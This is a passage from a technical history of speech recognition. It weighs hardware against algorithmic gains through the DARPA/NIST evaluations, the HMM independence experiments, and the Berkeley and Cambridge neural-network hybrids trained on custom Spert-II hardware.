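The best evidence that processors determined when continuous dictation reached the market is how Dragon chose its release date. In late 1993, when the industry expected continuous dictation to be at least five years away, the Bakers worked out from trends in speed and memory that the best desktop computers would manage it within a few years, and they rebuilt the company around that forecast. IBM's product came out two months after Dragon's. IBM had rushed it after word of Dragon's plans leaked, but that would not have helped if ordinary PCs had been too slow. Dragon specified a 133 MHz Pentium with 32 megabytes of memory, but Garfinkel found that the program needed a 200 MHz chip and at least 64 megabytes. By comparison, the computer that Carnegie Mellon's speech researchers used in 1976 had 4 megabytes.

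The case for algorithms is that those PCs would have been too slow for the older search methods. In *Improvements On The Pronunciation Prefix Tree Search Organization*, Alleva, Huang and Hwang needed a more efficient tree search to recognise speech in real time on a 120 MHz Pentium, with an error rate of 12.2% on a 5,000-word test. In a Karlsruhe thesis, Woszczyna (1998) made a recogniser 200 times faster to reach real time with a vocabulary of up to 65,000 words.

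These gains can be converted into years of waiting for better hardware. Huang and colleagues estimated that computing power for a given price doubled every 12 to 18 months. An eightfold gain like Ravishankar's is three doublings, or 3 to 4.5 years, and the 20-fold gain of Nguyen and colleagues equals about 4 to 6.5 years. The gains cannot meaningfully be multiplied together, because the methods overlap and each started from a different baseline. On this reckoning, continuous dictation would have arrived some time after 2000 without better search. The same doubling times imply that hardware improved at least 10,000-fold over the roughly 20 years since the Bakers' program at IBM, far more than any measured gain in search.

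Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless argued that clever search brought much larger gains in speed than faster hardware did. For the early 1990s they were probably right, because processors would have improved only four- to eightfold in three years. They had also seen special-purpose speech chips become obsolete before their designers had finished them. But better search depended partly on better hardware. They needed a workstation with a large memory, and they pointed out that cheap memory made it possible to store scores in advance instead of computing them as needed.

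The gain from their search also grew with the vocabulary. In tests with 1,500, 5,000 and 20,000 words, its computation grew as the cube root of the vocabulary, so eight times as many words took twice the computation. Compared with a method whose computation grows in proportion to the vocabulary, its advantage would be about six times as large at 20,000 words as at 1,500. Researchers whose machines could handle only small vocabularies therefore had much less to gain from inventing it.

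## The DARPA evaluations and the Switchboard plateau, 1988–2009

From the late 1980s, research laboratories took most of their harder tasks from a series of shared tests. DARPA, formerly ARPA, paid for much of the work, and the US standards institute NIST ran the tests. The laboratories could train on the same recordings and transcribed the same unseen speech, and NIST published the error rates. Comparisons between laboratories are therefore much more reliable for this period than for the 1970s.

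### How the tests worked

The Wall Street Journal tests of 1992, which used recordings of people reading newspaper sentences aloud, show how the evaluations worked. The training set for recognisers that had to work for any speaker contained about 7,200 sentences from 84 people (Pallett, 1992, *DARPA February 1992 Pilot Corpus CSR "Dry Run" Benchmark Test Results*). For the November round, NIST sent out new recordings on 20 October, the laboratories returned their transcripts by 23 November, and NIST sent back the scores on 2 December. The laboratories had practised on similar recordings, so they knew what kind of speech to expect but not which sentences.

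Every participant also had to run one baseline test with the same 5,000-word vocabulary and the same bigram language model, which predicts each word from the one before it. Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues (1993) report in *Benchmark Tests for the DARPA Spoken Language Program* that the six entries had word error rates from 6.9% to 15.0%. Because the language model was the same, these differences came from the acoustic models and the search. Carnegie Mellon had the lowest error rate, which a trigram model reduced to 5.3%.

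NIST also checked whether such differences could be due to chance. On the 5,000-word baseline, four statistical tests all put Carnegie Mellon ahead of the other five laboratories. On the 20,000-word test, only one of the four showed a significant difference between Carnegie Mellon and Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN).

NIST and DARPA recognised a weakness in the tests: developers could tune their systems to the expected kind of speech, and some declined to report results for recordings made with cheaper or more distant microphones. In December 1992 DARPA tried a "stress test", for which laboratories had to freeze their systems before they knew what the test material would be. The test included too few speakers to settle most comparisons.

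### Error rates on successive tasks

The table gives the best early and late results on three of the main tasks. The Resource Management figures and the comparisons with human listeners below come from Lippmann (1997), *Speech recognition by machines and humans*.

| Task | Kind of speech | Early error | Late error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource Management | Read requests to a naval database, 1,000 words | About 20% (late 1980s) | 3.6% (1991) |
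| Wall Street Journal | Read sentences, 5,000 words | 17.1% (February 1992) | 5.3% (November 1992) |
| Wall Street Journal | Read sentences, 20,000 words | 37.9% (February 1992) | 15.2% (November 1992) |
| Switchboard and similar calls | Telephone conversations | 43% (April 1995) | 15.2% (late 2004) |

The fall in the Wall Street Journal error rate within nine months overstates how much the methods improved. The February round was a trial run, held soon after the training recordings came out, and one laboratory described its results as "little more than pilot tests for debugging purposes". Much of the later gain probably came from finishing the recognisers. By 1995 the task had expanded to include an unlimited vocabulary and text from several business publications. The best recogniser had an error rate of 6.6% with a microphone close to the mouth and about 24% with a cheap one further away.

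Broadcast News, a test on radio and television recordings, ran separately from 1996 to 1999, according to NIST's *Benchmark Tests*, then joined a wider series that also covered telephone calls. *The Rich Transcription 2007 Meeting Recognition Evaluation* (Fiscus, Ajot and Garofolo, 2007) reports that by 2002 the error rate on news was approaching six times that of human listeners, and researchers began to look for a harder task.

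Testing also takes more work as error rates fall, because some words in any recording are unclear even to careful transcribers, and these words account for a growing share of the remaining errors. A fair comparison then needs either a much larger test or a much more carefully checked transcript. NIST and the laboratories moved on to meetings, where several people talk at once and the microphones sit on the table. The lowest error rate in the 2007 conference-room test was 40.6%.

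NIST's *Speech to Text*, a slide covering 1988 to 2003, plots read, broadcast and conversational speech on one chart. Such a chart is useful if one reads each task's line separately. Joining the lines would give error rates of 3.6% in 1991, 17.1% in early 1992, 43% in 1995 and 40.6% in 2007, as if recognisers had got worse. Speaking style alone can account for much of the difference between tasks. Lippmann describes an experiment in which Mitch Weintraub had people hold telephone conversations and later read transcripts of them aloud. The recogniser got 52.6% of the words wrong in the conversations and 28.8% in the readings.

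### Improvements to the standard recogniser

The leading entries kept the HMM with Gaussian mixtures, except for a few that used neural networks. In *Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program* (2006), Chen, Kingsbury and colleagues measured several of the main improvements on telephone speech. The table adds results from NIST's March 2000 telephone test and from ISIP, a speech research group at Mississippi State University.

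| Improvement | Error before and after | Relative reduction | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider sound context (IBM, 2004) | 1.6 points lower | About 7% | A larger search network |
| Speaker adaptation (best system, 1995) | 50% to 43% | 14% | A second pass over the speech |
| Discriminative training of the bells (IBM, 2004) | 22.1% to 20.6% | 7% | Recognising the training data |
| Adding discriminative training of the features (IBM, 2004) | 20.6% to 19.2% | 7% | Several more training passes |
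| Voting among recognisers (NIST, 2000) | 25.4% to 25.1% | 1% | Running every recogniser |

Wider context extends the idea of giving a phone different models for different neighbours. With 45 phones, a model that takes account of three neighbours on each side has 45^7 cases, or about 370 billion. A decision tree groups these cases by questions such as whether the sound two places ahead is a vowel. Cases with the same answers share one distribution, which left IBM with about 22,000 distributions. The search network still had to represent all the contexts, and building it the obvious way would have meant starting from the 370 billion cases. IBM's new algorithm applied one question at a time and shrank the network after each, so that it fitted on a machine with 6 gigabytes of memory. The measured gain is only for going from two neighbours on each side to three, so it doesn't show how much the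 original step from single phones to shared context-dependent states helped.

Speaker adaptation deals with the difference between the voice on the recording and the average voice in the training data. The recogniser first makes a rough transcript, which indicates which states produced which sounds. It then moves the centres of the bells towards the speaker's actual sounds and recognises the speech again. A few minutes of speech cannot provide a new estimate for each of 850,000 bells, so large groups of bells share one transformation:

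new centre = M × old centre + b

Here M is a matrix and b a list of numbers, both fitted to the speaker. IBM fitted a separate transformation for a group only if the group had enough speech assigned to it. A related method stretches or compresses the frequency scale to allow for the length of the speaker's vocal tract.

Discriminative training changes the goal of fitting the acoustic model. Ordinary training, called maximum likelihood, adjusts the bells so that the correct words W give the recorded sound A as high a probability as possible. Suppose a change raises the score of the correct sentence by 10% and that of a wrong sentence by 30%. Maximum likelihood accepts the change, even though it makes the mistake more likely. One form of discriminative training instead maximises this ratio:

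P(A|W) / sum over all word sequences V of [P(V) × P(A|V)]

The sum in the denominator includes rival word sequences, so the program has to find every word sequence that could plausibly match each training recording. In effect, it has to run speech recognition on the whole training set. For one of IBM's models, a single pass through 2,000 hours of speech took slightly over 80 processor-days.

IBM researchers had published this training method in 1986, but large-scale versions for conversational speech appeared only around 2000. Slow computers probably account for much of the delay. At the doubling times Huang and colleagues give, a 1992 processor would have needed more than 50 years to complete IBM's 80-day pass. Laboratories in 1992 trained smaller models on less speech, so their runs would have been shorter, but discriminative training still required far more computation than maximum likelihood.

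Combining recognisers helps because they make different mistakes. In March 2000 NIST aligned the transcripts from several laboratories and took a vote on each word. NIST (2000) lists an error of 25.1% for the combination and 25.4% for Cambridge University's recogniser alone. The gain may have been small because the next best laboratory's error was 29.0%. In 2004 IBM instead used one recogniser's transcript to adapt another to the speaker. This gave an error of 21.0%, compared with 21.4% when the recogniser was adapted with its own transcript.

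### Accuracy under a time limit

By 2004 the telephone test had separate categories for speed, and IBM entered one recogniser that ran in real time and another that was allowed ten times as long. Both were trained on the same 2,100 hours of speech. On the 2004 test, the real-time version had an error rate of 19.0% and the slower one 15.2%, a 20% relative reduction with ten times the recognition compute.

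Part of that reduction came from a wider search. Both versions began with a speaker-independent model of the same size and design. The fast version kept at most 5,000 states active at a time and had an error of 28.7% after this first pass. The slow version used a wider beam, kept up to 15,000 states active, and had an error of 26.7%. It also ran another acoustic model between the first and last passes, and rescored its results with a language model about 25 times larger.

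Better algorithms let systems do more work within the time limit. One of IBM's acoustic models used more detailed bell curves, which also described how the 39 numbers for each slice of sound varied together. Chen and colleagues cut its running time from 10 to 3.3 times real time on a 3 GHz Pentium 4 without losing accuracy. They first found the broad groups of curves near the sound, then stopped scoring any curve once its score fell too far behind. The extra passes still needed fast processors. The real-time version ran in 0.92 times real time on a 3.4 GHz Pentium 4 with 2 gigabytes of memory.

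A year of research could make up for a new limit on computing time. Prasad and colleagues describe the recogniser that BBN and the French laboratory LIMSI entered jointly in 2004. It took 18.3 times as long as the recording to process the speech, and its error was 13.5% on a test reserved for measuring progress. That was 22.8% lower in relative terms than the error of their 2003 entry, which had no time limit, so the 2003 error must have been about 17.5%.

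### Whether Switchboard stalled

Lippmann reports that one of the best recognisers for newspaper sentences got about 67% of the words wrong in an early test on Switchboard. In April 1995 the best error rate was 43%. In autumn 1997 it was 35.1% on a newer set of Switchboard calls and 53.7% on calls between family members.

Those figures come from different recordings, but two later comparisons each tested an older and a newer recogniser on the same recordings. Dragon's 1998 recogniser had an error rate of 30.0% on NIST's March 2000 test, against 25.4% for the best new entry. That is a relative reduction of 15%, although another laboratory might have done better than Dragon in 1998. On the 2003 test, the best recogniser of that year had an error rate of 20.4% and IBM's 2004 recogniser had 16.1%, a relative reduction of 21% in little more than a year. So error rates on conversational speech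 were still falling quickly in the first half of the 2000s.

The evidence is thin after 2004. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* lists no English telephone test after October of that year, and the rounds from 2005 to 2009 covered only meetings. In *Why has (reasonably accurate) Automatic Speech Recognition been so hard to achieve?*, Wegmann and Gillick (2010) still put the error rate on English telephone speech at around 15%, citing IBM's paper on its 2004 recogniser. They thought the gains from more data and discriminative training had slowed and might have run their course. The judgement of these two experienced researchers makes a plateau after 2004 plausible, but it is much weaker evidence than yearly tests would have been.

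The rapid gains before 2004 came during DARPA's EARS programme (Effective, Affordable, Reusable Speech-to-Text), which paid for both research and a large new collection of telephone calls. Volunteers phoned in and talked with strangers about a set topic, such as health or terrorism. IBM's training data grew from 360 to 2,100 hours. In a direct comparison on the 2003 test, the extra data lowered the error rate from 30.2% to 25.9%, a relative reduction of 14%. About half of the reduction came from the better language model and half from the better acoustic model.

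Chen and colleagues judged that the extra data helped about as much as IBM's algorithmic improvements, but by their figures it could have helped more. The data multiplied the error by 0.86, and all the changes together multiplied the best 2003 error by 0.79. On a logarithmic scale, the data would then account for about 65% of the reduction. This may be too high, because the data experiment used a much less accurate recogniser than the final one, and extra data may help a weak recogniser more. A share between a half and two thirds seems reasonable.

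The extra data counts as scaling up rather than an algorithmic gain, and training on nearly six times as much speech takes nearly six times as much computation per pass. The remaining third to a half of the reduction was not purely algorithmic either, because discriminative training, adaptation and repeated passes used more computing power.

### Machines and human listeners

Lippmann compared the best published machine results with those of people on the same or similar speech.

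| Speech | Machine error | Human error |
|---|---|---|
| Strings of digits (share of strings wrong) | 0.72% | 0.009% |
| Letters of the alphabet | 5% | 1.6% |
| Resource Management, normal grammar | 3.6% | 0.1% |
| Business news, good microphone | 6.6% | 0.4% |
| Switchboard | 43% | 4% |

The human figures differ in quality. The Resource Management result comes from one listener, who missed 3 of 2,561 words, and the business-news figure is a majority vote among three people. The Switchboard figure comes from comparing transcribers' work with a transcript of more than 14,000 words that linguists and speech scientists had checked repeatedly. But the comparison also favours machines, because it uses the best recogniser for each task and no single recogniser achieved all these results.

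People kept a large advantage over machines even when they couldn't use the speaker's meaning to help them. Lippmann tested this with nonsense sentences made from 1,000 one-syllable words, such as "The cuff golf told the hold dive". Listeners missed only 2% of the inserted words. The closest machine test was Resource Management with no grammar, where every word was equally likely at each point, and the best recogniser missed 17%. People therefore heard the individual sounds much better, and Lippmann recommended more research on acoustic modelling.

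Noise increased the difference between human and machine error. When researchers added the sound of a car at 60 miles per hour to newspaper sentences, human error stayed near 1%. At the loudest noise level, machine error rose to 12.8% even with an algorithm that adapted to the noise, and exceeded 40% without one.

### What Wegmann and Gillick found wrong with the HMM

Wegmann and Gillick, who had both worked at Dragon, looked for the fault in the acoustic model. Researchers knew that the HMM's assumption of independent slices of sound was false, but not how many errors it caused. The two trained a deliberately simple recogniser on 66 hours of Wall Street Journal speech, with a single Gaussian for each of 1,500 shared states. Its error rate was 18% on about an hour of test speech.

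They first created artificial speech that obeyed every assumption of the model. For each test sentence, the program followed the correct chain of states, stayed in each for a random length of time, and drew every list of 39 numbers at random from that state's bell curve. The recogniser's error rate on this speech was only 0.2%, so its states were easy to tell apart when the assumptions held.

Artificial speech differs from real speech in two ways. Its slices are independent, and its numbers follow a bell-shaped distribution. To separate the effects of these differences, Wegmann and Gillick used resampling. They matched the real test speech to the HMM states and collected the slices belonging to each state. Then they rebuilt every sentence, replacing each slice with a random one from the same state. The slices in the new sentences were independent, but because they came from real speech, they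 fitted a bell-shaped distribution as badly as before. The error was about 0.5%, which showed that dependence between slices had caused most of the errors on real speech and the shape of the distributions had caused few.

Another experiment mixed real and resampled slices. The recogniser stayed in each state for an average of 3.4 slices, and the program changed the slices within each stretch.

| Slices in each stretch | Word error rate |
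|---|---|
| All real, in their original order | 17.7% |
| First real slice, repeated | 23.8% |
| First slice real, the rest resampled | 5.7% |
| First resampled slice, repeated | 4.4% |
| All resampled | 0.6% |

Replacing the repeated copies with the other real slices reduced the error by 26%, from 23.8% to 17.7%. With resampled slices, the same step reduced it by 86%, from 4.4% to 0.6%. Neighbouring slices of real speech are so alike that each adds little information, but the HMM multiplies their probabilities as if they were independent. A long vowel that fits the wrong word slightly better can therefore outweigh a short consonant that fits the right one.

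Engineers had long corrected for this by giving the language model extra weight. Wegmann and Gillick raised its probabilities to the 16th power for real speech, whereas the correct power for artificial speech was 1. When they left it at 16 by mistake, the error rate on artificial speech was 2.0%, and 100 passes of discriminative training reduced it to 0.7%. In another test, they deliberately distorted the scores of some sounds. This raised the error rate to 32.4%, and the same training brought it back below 1%. They concluded that discriminative training probably helps with real speech partly by crudely correcting for the false assumption of independence. If so, laboratories were using a lot of computing power in training to make up for a defect in the model.

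Removing the assumption would not necessarily cut the error on real speech to 0.5%, because resampling also breaks up other lasting mismatches, such as an unusual pronunciation that affects every slice of a vowel. It also mixed the voices of different speakers. When Wegmann and Gillick drew slices only from the same speaker, the error was 2.0%, which they suspected was partly because they had too few slices per speaker. Better models that kept the assumption also reduced the original error, from 18% to 12% with ten bells per state and to below 6% with larger, more sophisticated models.

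Wegmann and Gillick believed this was close to the limit for a single HMM recogniser with maximum-likelihood training, and attributed the remaining 5% or so to dependence between slices. If they were right, more computing power for the same kind of model would have gained little on this test. Researchers had already proposed models that dropped the independence assumption, including some that treated a whole segment of speech as one unit, but these needed more complex estimation methods. In 2010 the HMM was still the usual choice in commercial products and research.

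## Neural networks on custom hardware, 1988–1999

A few laboratories in the DARPA tests kept the HMM but scored the sound with a neural network instead of Gaussian mixtures. Two of them, the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley and a group in Cambridge University's engineering department, worked closely together. Training their networks took so much computation that the Berkeley researchers and their university colleagues built their own computers and designed a microprocessor.

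### A network inside the HMM

The Berkeley networks had a simple structure. *Connectionist Probability Estimators in HMM Speech Recognition* (Renals, Morgan and colleagues, 1994) describes one that took in nine neighbouring slices of sound, each summarised by 26 numbers. Each of about 1,000 hidden units multiplied these 234 inputs by its own weights, added the results and squashed the sum into a fixed range. Each of 69 output units, one per phone, did the same with the hidden units' values. The network had about 300,000 weights.

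During training, the target for each slice was 1 for the correct phone and 0 for every other phone. A network trained this way learns to put out probabilities. Suppose a certain pattern of sound is an "s" 70% of the time and a "z" the other 30%. No single output y for "s" can be right every time, and the average squared error is:

0.7 × (1 − y)² + 0.3 × y²

This is smallest when y is 0.7, the probability of "s" given the sound. Hervé Bourlard and Christian Wellekens had proved the general result by 1990. It holds exactly only if the network is large enough and training reaches the lowest possible error. In practice training stops short of that, but Renals and colleagues report that the outputs were still good estimates of the probabilities.

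As in any hybrid system, the recogniser divides each output by the phone's frequency in the training data and passes the result to the HMM as a score. If the network gives "s" 0.6 and "z" 0.3, and they make up 6% and 2% of the training slices, their scores are 10 and 15. The audio matches "z" better, and "s" had the higher output only because it is more common. Without the division, the recogniser would count each phone's frequency twice, because its dictionary and language model already make common phones more probable. Bourlard and Morgan warn in *Hybrid HMM/ANN Systems for Speech Recognition* that using the raw outputs can make recognition significantly worse.

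On one Resource Management test, an HMM with a single Gaussian-mixture model per phone had an error rate of 11.0%. Replacing the mixtures with the network reduced the error to 5.8%. Some of this improvement came from the network's larger size, since a network with only as many parameters as the Gaussian system had an error of about 8.0%. The standard HMM, with over 3,000 models for phones in different contexts, did better than the network, at 3.8%. Combining the scores of the two reduced the error to 3.2%, so the network had captured information that the standard HMM had not.

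One likely reason is that the network took nine slices as input at once and could learn how neighbouring slices vary together. The HMM still multiplied the scores of successive slices as if they were independent, so the network only weakened the independence assumption, which Wegmann and Gillick later blamed for most errors.

Researchers at Cambridge used recurrent networks, which feed their hidden values back in as inputs at the next step. *Connectionist Speech Recognition of Broadcast News* (Robinson, Cook and colleagues, 2000) describes networks that used everything from the start of a recording to four slices past the current one. The researchers often trained a second network to run backwards from the end and averaged the logarithms of the two sets of probabilities. Each extra network combined this way, up to four, removed about 8% of the errors.

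### Why networks took longer to train

Training a network involves three operations on every weight for every slice of speech. The program runs the slice through the network, passes the error back from the outputs to calculate each weight's contribution, and then adjusts the weights. All the phones share the hidden units, so a slice of "s" also changes the weights that help recognise "m".

Each slice of audio affects far fewer parameters in a Gaussian mixture model (GMM) than in a neural network. The training program assigns the slice to one state, or divides it among a few, and adds it to running totals for the Gaussians in those states. It updates the Gaussians only once per pass through the data.

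Each slice of audio used in training adjusts far more parameters in a neural network than in a GMM, even when the GMM has more parameters overall. *The 1998 HTK Broadcast News Transcription System*, by Woodland, Hain and colleagues, describes a GMM system with 6,684 states and 12 bell curves per state. If each bell curve has a weight, plus a centre and a width for each of 39 numbers, the system has about 6.3 million parameters. A slice that belongs to one state contributes to about 950 of them. In the largest Berkeley network, each slice adjusted all of the roughly 2.5 million weights, about 2,600 times as many.

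Better training methods recovered a little of this. Renals and colleagues started each output unit with a constant based on how common its phone was, and presented the slices in random order. Together these changes cut the number of passes through the data from ten to five. Bourlard and Morgan describe halving the size of the adjustments when accuracy on held-out speech stopped improving, and from then on making only one pass at each size. This cut the number of passes by almost half, with little effect on accuracy. These algorithmic gains reduced training compute, but the researchers needed far more than a factor of two.

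### Signal processors and the Spert-II board

The Berkeley group's earlier machine, the Ring Array Processor, used commercial signal-processing chips. *Software for ANN training on a Ring Array Processor*, by Kohn, Bilmes and colleagues, describes boards with four chips, each capable of 32 million arithmetic operations per second. Each chip stored part of the network's weights and computed the values of some of its units. The chips then passed these values around a ring until every chip had the full set. The number of transfers grew with the number of units, while the arithmetic grew with the number of weights, so communication took a smaller share of the time in larger networks.

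Machines with up to 40 chips reached 106 million connection updates per second, each of which adjusts one weight for one training example. Kohn and colleagues had already run studies that would have taken a workstation of the time more than a century. The 300,000-weight network took one to two days to train on 16 chips. According to Renals and colleagues, the machine did matrix arithmetic about a hundred times as fast as their workstations, which implies that the same training would have taken 100 to 200 days on one workstation.

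Cambridge trained its recurrent networks on an array of 28 such chips. The array's memory limited the networks to 256 feedback units, or about 80,000 weights.

In 1991, the Berkeley researchers asked whether networks with several million parameters would be useful, which led them to build the next machine. University of California, Berkeley's *Construction of a Connectionist Network Supercomputer* (1997) states that experiments of this size on real problems were not feasible with any computer they could buy. They considered a chip that could do only network arithmetic, but speech recognition also involves preparing the sound and searching for words. If the network accounts for 80% of the running time, making it 100 times faster speeds up the whole program less than fivefold. The team therefore designed a general-purpose processor that was especially good at arithmetic on long lists of numbers.

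This processor, the T0, went onto Spert-II, a plug-in board for Sun workstations. Wawrzynek, Asanovic and colleagues explain in *SPERT-II* that the area of a multiplier on a chip grows with the square of the number of digits it handles. Earlier experiments had shown that networks trained about as well with 16-bit weights as with ordinary floating-point numbers, so the designers could use small multipliers and fit eight of them on the chip. The chip ran at 40 MHz, and the board had 8 megabytes of memory.

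| Network | Spert-II | Mid-range workstation | High-end workstation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 hidden units | 55.8 | 7.0 | 16.7 |
| 4,000 hidden units | 78.7 | 4.2 | 17.2 |

The figures are in millions of connection updates per second during training. For the larger network, the board was 19 times as fast as the mid-range machine and almost five times as fast as the high-end one. At the doubling times that Huang and colleagues give, ordinary computers would need roughly four to six years to make up the first lead and two to three years to make up the second, while the whole project took five years.

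The university's engineers built more than 50 Spert systems, and in the later years every speech researcher in the project had one. The engineers also combined four boards into a shared machine that performed more than a billion connection updates per second.

### Size Matters

This equipment let researchers measure how accuracy depended on network size and the amount of training speech. In *Size matters*, Ellis and Morgan (1999) trained networks with 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 hidden units, each size separately on 9.25, 18.5, 37 and 74 hours of Broadcast News, the DARPA test on radio and television recordings. All sixteen networks had a single hidden layer, nine slices of input and 54 outputs. The test set was about half an hour of speech from the 1997 evaluation.

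For a fixed number of passes, training compute is proportional to the number of weights times the number of slices. The table gives the smallest and largest runs and the four that needed equal compute. The ratio of slices to weights is based on 13 numbers per slice and one slice every 16 milliseconds.

| Hidden units | Hours of speech | Slices per weight | Relative compute | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
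| 500 | 9.25 | 24 | 1 | 42.8% |
| 500 | 74 | 195 | 8 | 39.2% |
| 1,000 | 37 | 49 | 8 | 36.5% |
| 2,000 | 18.5 | 12 | 8 | 37.2% |
| 4,000 | 9.25 | 3 | 8 | 40.3% |
| 4,000 | 74 | 24 | 64 | 33.7% |

The error rates of the four equal-compute runs differ by up to 3.8 points, so it mattered how the researchers divided their computing power between a bigger network and more speech. If they had all 74 hours of recordings but only enough computing time to train the 500-unit network on them, they would have done better to discard half the speech and double the network. That reduced the error from 39.2% to 36.5% with the same computing time. Ellis and Morgan estimated that the best ratio for a limited training time was about 25 slices per weight. This fits the table, where the two best equal-compute runs have ratios of 49 and 12. Those two runs differ by only about 40 words in a test of some 5,900,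 which is too few to locate the optimum precisely.

The smallest and largest runs both have a ratio of 24, close to the best. They therefore show what more computing power could achieve when the researchers divided it well. From one to the other, compute grew 64-fold and the error rate fell from 42.8% to 33.7%, a relative reduction of 21%. Suppose the error follows a power law, the form that later scaling laws also take:

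error = k × compute^(−a)

The constant k cancels when one run is divided by the other, which leaves:

a = log(42.8 / 33.7) / log(64) ≈ 0.0575

With this exponent, doubling the compute removes about 4% of the errors. Halving the error rate takes about 170,000 times as much compute (2^(1/0.0575)). That is a little over 17 doublings, which would take 17 to 26 years if computing power for a given price doubled every 12 to 18 months.

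The calculation relies on a curve through two points, which are too few to test its assumptions. It assumes that the exponent stays the same far beyond the range of the experiment and that the error could eventually fall to zero. It also assumes that the amount of speech and the size of the network grow together, while the design of the network, the dictionary and the language model stay the same.

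The middle of the table suggests that the first assumption is too optimistic. At eight times the smallest run's compute, the power law predicts an error of 38.0%, but the best network reached 36.5%. The first eightfold increase removed 15% of the errors and the second only 8%. Ellis and Morgan also saw diminishing returns from doubling both data and network size in their largest systems. If the exponent had stayed at about 0.038, its value over the second eightfold increase, halving the error would have taken about 70 million times the compute.

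On the fitted curve, going from 39.2% to 36.5% requires about 3.5 times as much compute, so choosing the better allocation helped about as much as increasing compute by that factor. Researchers could identify the better allocation only by training many networks, and the sixteen runs together took 3.5 times as much computation as the largest one alone.

### The 21-day run

Despite the diminishing returns, the researchers doubled the network and the training data once more, to 8,000 hidden units and 142 hours of speech. Training took 21 days on the special hardware and required about 10^15 parameter updates. With 2.5 million weights and 32 million slices, that is about a dozen passes through the data. At the speeds in the Spert-II comparison, the same training would have taken almost two years on the high-end workstation and more than seven on the mid-range one.

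A run of 10^15 updates in 21 days averages about 550 million per second, seven times the speed that Wawrzynek and colleagues measured on one board. The researchers must have used several boards or much faster software.

Ellis (1998), in *Broadcast News*, gives the results for a series of networks that used a different summary of the sound, designed to withstand echoes and noise:

| Hidden units | Hours of speech | Training time | Error alone | Error combined with recurrent networks |
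|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37 | 4 days | 38.6% | 30.4% |
| 4,000 | 74 | 7 days | 35.3% | 29.3% |
| 8,000 | 142 | 21 days | 31.6% | 26.8% |

The last step used 3.8 times the compute. Applied to this series, the power law predicts an error of 32.7% for the largest network, slightly above the measured 31.6%. Better labels may explain the difference. An earlier recogniser automatically labels each slice of the training speech with a phone, so each improved network can relabel the speech for the next one. One round of relabelling had reduced the error of the 2,000-unit network from 39.4% to 38.6%, and the labels for the 8,000-unit network had gone through two more rounds than those for the 4,000-unit network.

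These tests used heavy pruning. With a wider search, the 8,000-unit network had an error rate of 29.7% and Cambridge's recurrent networks 27.2%, although each recurrent network had only about a thirtieth as many weights. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the large network, because the researchers restricted it to the frequencies that a telephone carries so that it would make different mistakes from the recurrent networks. Combining the two kinds of network reduced the error to 25.4%. Nearly all of that improvement was on noisy, telephone and spontaneous speech. On prepared speech in a studio, the error fell only from 14.4% to 14.3%.

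### Against the best Gaussian systems of 1998

In the 1998 Broadcast News evaluation, the Berkeley and Cambridge researchers entered a recogniser that combined the 8,000-unit network with several recurrent ones. Ellis lists error rates of 21.7% and 20.0% on the two halves of the test, or about 20.9% overall. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) gives the lowest error rate of any system as 13.5%. Woodland and colleagues, in the same Cambridge department, got 13.8% using Gaussian mixtures.

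Robinson and colleagues put their error rate about 30% above that of the best systems, but by these figures it was over 50% higher. They attributed much of the difference to the lack of any adaptation to speakers and recording conditions. Results from the successive stages of Woodland and colleagues' recogniser support this. Its first pass, which used neither adaptation nor correction for the speaker's vocal-tract length, had an error rate of 19.9%, only one percentage point below the hybrid's final result. Adding the vocal-tract correction and separate models for men and women reduced this to 17.5%. Adaptation, wider phonetic context and better language models accounted for most of the remaining improvement.

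The hybrid's builders had partly chosen to work on other things, but adapting their system to a speaker was also harder. The usual method shifts the centres of the bell curves towards the speaker's voice, and networks don't have these curves. They had to be trained further on the speaker's own speech, a method that was much less developed at the time.

The hybrids did need less computation for recognition. Bourlard and Morgan report that in a European evaluation, Cambridge's hybrid was slightly more accurate than the other leading European systems and used about a tenth of the processing time. The network's probabilities took little computation because there were only a few dozen phones to score. The decoder could also ignore any phone to which the network gave a very low probability at that moment, which typically cut the search by more than 60% with little or no loss of accuracy. By 1998,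 a version with only recurrent networks could transcribe news in real time on a 450 MHz Pentium II, with an error rate of about 26.5%.

The hybrid used more compute than a Gaussian system in training and less in recognition. In the 1990s, this was a poor trade for anyone who wanted the lowest error rate. A Gaussian system almost certainly needed less training compute to reach a given error rate on Broadcast News, so the network's compute-equivalent gain in training was probably below one.

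### One hidden layer and 54 outputs

The networks also lacked two features that more computing power alone would not have provided. Each of the 54 outputs in Ellis and Morgan's study represented a phone regardless of its neighbours, while the Gaussian systems distinguished thousands of context-dependent states. A directly equivalent network would have needed an output for each state. With 8,000 hidden units and 6,684 outputs, its last layer alone would have had 53 million weights, more than 20 times as many as the whole network had with 54 outputs.

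Renals and colleagues described a cheaper way, which splits the probability in two:

P(phone, context | sound) = P(phone | sound) × P(context | phone, sound)

The existing network estimates the first factor, and a small additional network estimates the second. Cambridge used this method for 676 context-dependent phones in the 1998 evaluation. But Robinson and colleagues had found that their networks worked best with fewer states than a Gaussian system, so they had little reason to use thousands of outputs.

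The other missing feature was depth. A recurrent network is deep in one sense, because information passes through the same weights at every time step, but the Berkeley networks had only one hidden layer between the sound and the phones. Adding layers need not have made each run longer. A network with four hidden layers of 450 units each would have had about 684,000 weights, the same as the 4,000-unit network in Ellis and Morgan's grid, and would have needed about the same computation for each slice. But finding out how to train it well would have taken many runs, and a single run of this size could occupy the custom hardware for days.

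## Deep neural networks on graphics processors, 2009–2012

In 2009 Abdel-rahman Mohamed, George Dahl and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto trained networks with up to eight hidden layers to recognise phones in TIMIT, a small collection of read sentences. Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury (2013) recall in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* that the result was only slightly better than that of the best existing system. But researchers at Microsoft found that the two systems made very different errors, which encouraged them to study deep networks further.

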